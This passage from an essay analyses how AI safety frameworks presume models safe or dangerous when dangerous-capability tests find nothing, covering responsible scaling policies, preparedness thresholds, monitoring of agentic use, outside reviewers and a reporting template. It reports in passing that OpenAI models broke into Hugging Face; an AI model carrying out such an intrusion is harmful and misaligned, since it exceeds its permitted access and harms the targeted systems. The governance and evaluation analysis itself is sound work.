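In the middle row, the evidence modestly favours the worrying rate, but a regulator who presumes safety still releases the model. That regulator has a 74% chance of releasing a model with a 10% success rate. One who presumes danger would never release a model on the evidence of ten attempts.

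The presumption also changes what a developer gains from testing. If regulators presume safety, a developer who wants to release a model does best with a small test, because small tests seldom reject either presumption. The same developer has a reason to pay for more attempts if regulators presume danger. I think this is the best argument for presuming danger when the developer runs the tests, and it holds even for someone who thinks most models are harmless.

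Likelihoodists and Bayesians presume neither hypothesis, since swapping the two just inverts the likelihood ratio. Bayesians can still favour one side when they decide, but they do so through the prior odds and L, so other people can see by how much.

### What the safety frameworks ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets "a strong argument" as the standard for a model that has crossed a capability threshold. For the lower of two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. This standard presumes danger until the developer argues otherwise, but Anthropic doesn't quantify "strong" or "significantly". It also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed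 a threshold.

The standard is also a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. The original policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for Critical models the requirement also covers development. The burden is on the developer once a model "reaches" a threshold, which leaves open how much evidence is needed to show that it has. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for broadening the burden so that developers have to produce structured safety documentation before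 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, meant to flag a model that may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. An alert requires only that possibility, but a model that triggers no alert is presumed not to reach the level before the next round.

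The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, places the burden of proof on the developer from the start. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainties such as whether tests brought out the model's full capabilities. But they define and justify their own criteria for what is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law.

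Industry guidance mixes the two presumptions. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which a developer first tries to show that a new model is less capable than one already judged safe, and moves on to harder tests if it cannot. That presumes danger, although the conclusion is no stronger than the evidence that cleared the older model. In the last step, a simulation of the threat, a developer can show that risk is low if the model "does not appear to enable" the attack. Taken literally, this presumes safety, and a model would nearly always pass if the simulation were small enough. The Forum does advise developers to aim for sufficient statistical power, but it doesn't say how much is sufficient.

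None of these standards includes a prior, an error rate or a likelihood ratio, but the verdicts that companies issue under them resemble the conclusions of different statistical schools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", which is a posterior probability expressed in words. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" has the form of a frequentist test that failed to reject a hypothesis.

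If a policy presumes that a model is safe until a warning sign appears, and dangerous afterwards, its strictness is limited by the test for warning signs. Suppose a developer screens models with ten attempts each and investigates only those that succeed at least twice. For 74% of models with a 10% success rate, the developer will never have to make a strong argument for safety. Tightening the screening test would help more than making the second stage stricter.

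### Two decisions that turned on the wording

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. Taken literally, this would be true of almost any model, since no test can rule out a very low success rate. OpenAI said it only after Astra's preliminary results showed "strong enough performance", so the trigger was a positive finding, whose size OpenAI did not state.

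The announcement immediately led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by 18 August the company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company did not say that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

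If OpenAI had waited for that belief, Astra's controls would have come 25 days later. The looser standard was reasonable because the precautions were a small burden compared with the danger. If the harm from an unprotected Critical model would be 1,000 times the burden of the precautions, they are worth taking whenever the probability that the model is Critical is above about 0.1%.

The choice of standard also matters for the models that broke into Hugging Face. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that several experts thought the incident showed Critical capability. OpenAI's definition requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems or a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets. Whether one break-in proves that the models meet this definition is debatable, but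 it surely made Critical capability harder to rule out.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic stated in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. If the policy had said only "observe", Anthropic would have had no basis for the finding in its filing.

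People had already drawn different conclusions from the earlier evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it "plausible" that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in Anthropic's private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. After reading METR's findings and the policy, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that they already had.

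With an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether one starts by presuming that the threshold has been crossed. To reject "2 or more" at the 5% level, Anthropic would need a standard error below about 0.02, and nobody measures the pace of research that precisely. "Plausible" and "probably not" can also both be true, so a policy has to specify which of them should trigger action.

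### What each school would publish

A likelihoodist would publish the counts and either the whole likelihood curve or the likelihood ratio between specified rates. A frequentist would add the test plan, including the stopping rule and the number of other tests. A Bayesian would add a prior, or preferably several, and the posterior from each.

Most of this fits in one form. Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for reporting a null result, which evaluators would fill in for each model and each category of harm. The main fields, completed for our 30 failures, look like this:

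| Field | Entry | Schools that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation procedure and trial unit | Fixed prompt and tools; one fresh run | All three |
| Trials and events | n = 30, k = 0 | All three |
| Success rate if dangerous, and if acceptable | 10% and 1% | All three |
| Upper confidence bound | 9.5% (95%, one-sided) | Frequentist |
| Power | 74% chance of clearing a model at 1% | Frequentist |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.057 | Likelihood and Bayesian |
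| Threshold, with L and prior odds | 0.01, from 100 and 1 | Bayesian |

With several tasks or prompt families, all three schools also need the correlation between attempts, which has its own field. The example assumes a success rate for a dangerous model, but Kaur wants evaluators to measure it with a positive control.

The template lacks fields for the stopping rule and for the weighting within a composite hypothesis, and both are worth adding. It has no weighting field because Kaur compares single rates. Kaur does separately recommend registering the sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. Even the template's most basic fields would improve on current practice. In nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one rate of harmful behaviour reported with both an exact count of events and an exact number of trials, and no rate reported with the correlation needed to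 interpret it.

### Who should supply the prior

Kaur's threshold field requires the evaluator to state L and the prior odds. I think evaluators should leave both to whoever makes the decision, much as a forensic expert leaves the prior to the court. L is a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, and being skilled at running tests doesn't give evaluators the authority to make it. The evaluator is often the developer, which profits from a low L and a low prior. If the evaluator's prior already includes results from earlier models, the regulator may also count those results twice.

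Evaluators can help with the decision without stating L or the prior odds, by reporting the value of L times the prior odds at which the decision changes. Thirty failures justify release if that product is at most 17, and 49 failures justify it up to 107. For a regulator with an L of 100, 30 failures are enough if the prior odds are below about 1 to 6, and the regulator can then argue about whether they are that low.

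The main difficulty is that the people best placed to judge the prior often work for the developer. They know how the model was trained, how related unreleased models performed and what the company expects next. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating material that included forecasts for future models, so readers of the November announcement could not check its basis. A regulator without such information may pick a prior that is independent but badly wrong, as the virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial were. Often the developer also makes the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on a risk report, so one company supplies the evidence, sets the prior and judges how bad each wrong decision would be.

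Outside reviewers with access to private information are the most promising remedy. Anthropic's policy requires at least one such reviewer when a report on models that have crossed the AI research threshold is heavily redacted, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. A reviewer can reject an argument without proving the opposite. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Reviewers could also publish their own prior odds, with reasons, even when they have to keep the underlying data confidential.
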